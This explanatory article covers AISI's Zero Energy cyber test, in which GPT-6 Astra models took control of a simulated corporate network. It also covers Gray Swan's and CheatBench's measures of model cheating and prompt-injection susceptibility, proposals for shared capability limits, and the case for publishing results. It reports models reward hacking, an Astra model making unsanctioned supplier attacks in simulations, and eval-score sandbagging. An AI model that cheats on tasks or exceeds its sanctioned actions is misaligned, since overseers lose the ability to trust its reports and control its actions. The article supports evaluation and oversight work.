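AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

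An earlier simulation, The Last Ones, had represented a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way to take it over. The models had to gain administrative control of its research section, and AISI gave them no hints. It published these results on 1 December:

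| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time.

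Even twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success was not luck, because a model with a true success rate below 78% under these conditions would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. AISI also observed both Astra models testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier simulations.

How much the result says about real networks depends on the conditions:

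| Condition in the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Easier than with the public versions |
| A setup error gave the models extra internal access at the start, though no login credentials | Easier |
| The network had automated defences but no security team | Easier than at a well-defended company |
| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Probably easier |
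| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear |
| The models had no internet access and no human help | Probably harder |

The setup error matters most for interpreting the result. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing the starting point as "assumed compromise". The test is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they have some access to a network, but not of whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points separately in the next version.

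CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports AISI's view that the findings support OpenAI's judgement that both models meet its Critical threshold. The findings fit the second part of the threshold's definition well, since the models devised new approaches to a hardened target when given only a general goal. The attack's starting point leaves some doubt about whether it was "end-to-end", as the definition requires. The test did not address the first part, which concerns finding unknown flaws in many real critical systems.

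Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as writing that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh also considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He inferred this from the weak security that the NCSC often encounters rather than from a measurement. His inference is plausible because Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. A better estimate would need tests against human defenders and a representative sample of network designs.

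Help Net Security reports that Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach similar cyber abilities during 2027, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has found them four to six months behind. Adding that delay to GPT-6 Astra's September release gives January to March 2027. However, AISI cautioned when it published its estimate of the gap in July that the figure did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's date is therefore reasonable to plan around but is not a firm forecast.

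### Capability is not risk

The risk from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how it tends to behave. Suppose a closed model succeeds at a harmful task every time, but its safeguards block 99% of the people who try to misuse it, while an open-weight model succeeds at the same task 20% of the time and has no working safeguards. A person trying to cause harm then has a 1% chance of success with the stronger model and a 20% chance with the weaker one.

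Behaviour varies as much as ability does. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests. One measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report these results:

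| Test | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Successful prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%; Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% |

Someone deciding where to let GPT-6.2 Astra work needs to know both its capabilities and its cheating rate. It took over AISI's network in every run but also cheated least, so it would look like the most dangerous model in the table judged by capabilities alone and the safest judged by cheating rate.

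In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to 0%, because agents often get opportunities to cheat in ordinary work. Even at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan also argues that a model learns to cheat in training and may carry the habit over to more serious tasks.

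Results depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, had a rate of 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have scored at least 39%, yet OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's ranking. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes keep cheating under control. A rate measured without such instructions may overstate how often the model would cheat for a user who gives them.

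A low cheating rate also does not guarantee good behaviour in other areas. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its successor was the least dishonest model in Gray Swan's test. Catalogues would do better to report propensities separately than to combine them into one safety score.

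### Limits tied to a shared measure

Under existing policies, each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

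A shared score is useful because developers can calculate it during training, before they know which dangerous abilities a model has. But nobody knows which score corresponds to which danger. The compute threshold in California's SB 53 has a similar problem, since it can miss capable models.

Limits based on other measures would have different problems. Existing ECI scores shift as new results are added, so a model could cross an ECI limit without changing. A limit based on METR's time horizon would have been hard to enforce for much of 2026, when METR's tasks gave no reliable results above 16 hours.

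A shared measure would be more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding what is safe. Developers could agree to pause at a certain score, run a full set of dangerous-capability tests with outside evaluators, and choose safeguards based on the results. If the score were slightly wrong, the tests would come too early or too late, but nobody would judge a model safe on the score alone. A general index may underrate specialised models, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, so they could still go untested. An agreement would therefore need tests at regular intervals too, whatever the score.

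### Should developers and evaluators publish capability results?

Publishing capability results lets outsiders check a developer's safety decisions and gives people time to prepare. On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh admitted that the NCSC's recommended precautions were not new, but said the urgency was. That urgency came from the test result, so keeping the result secret would have made it much less useful to defenders.

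Critics worry that published results can guide misuse, because a criminal can learn from them which model to try, what it can do and roughly what it costs. Evaluators usually respond by publishing the result without the method, as AISI did for high-risk tasks in its Trends Report. Criminals can often find out what a public model does by using it, but a hospital deciding how quickly to install security updates cannot easily run its own simulated attack.

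This reply is good but incomplete, because knowing that something is possible can itself help people do it. It may have helped the users who got public models to repeat OpenAI's proof about non-sofic groups. Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. Companies can install a software update within hours, but a country cannot protect its population against a new disease that fast, so the case for withholding or delaying detailed results is stronger in biology than in cyber security.

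Another objection is that published scores give developers a target. Developers may train for the test, which makes the score less meaningful, or speed up their work to overtake a rival. Keeping the questions private reduces the first problem but does little about the second, since a company can race for a high score on a test it has never seen. A target can be useful when the test measures behaviour. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the company's tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica. But a model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test.

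Capability thresholds give developers an incentive to get low scores if a high score would oblige them to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. A developer can lower a model's score by putting less effort into eliciting its capabilities. Keeping results secret would make this harder to detect, but publishing the score alone would not be enough, because readers need the test conditions to judge how hard the developer tried.
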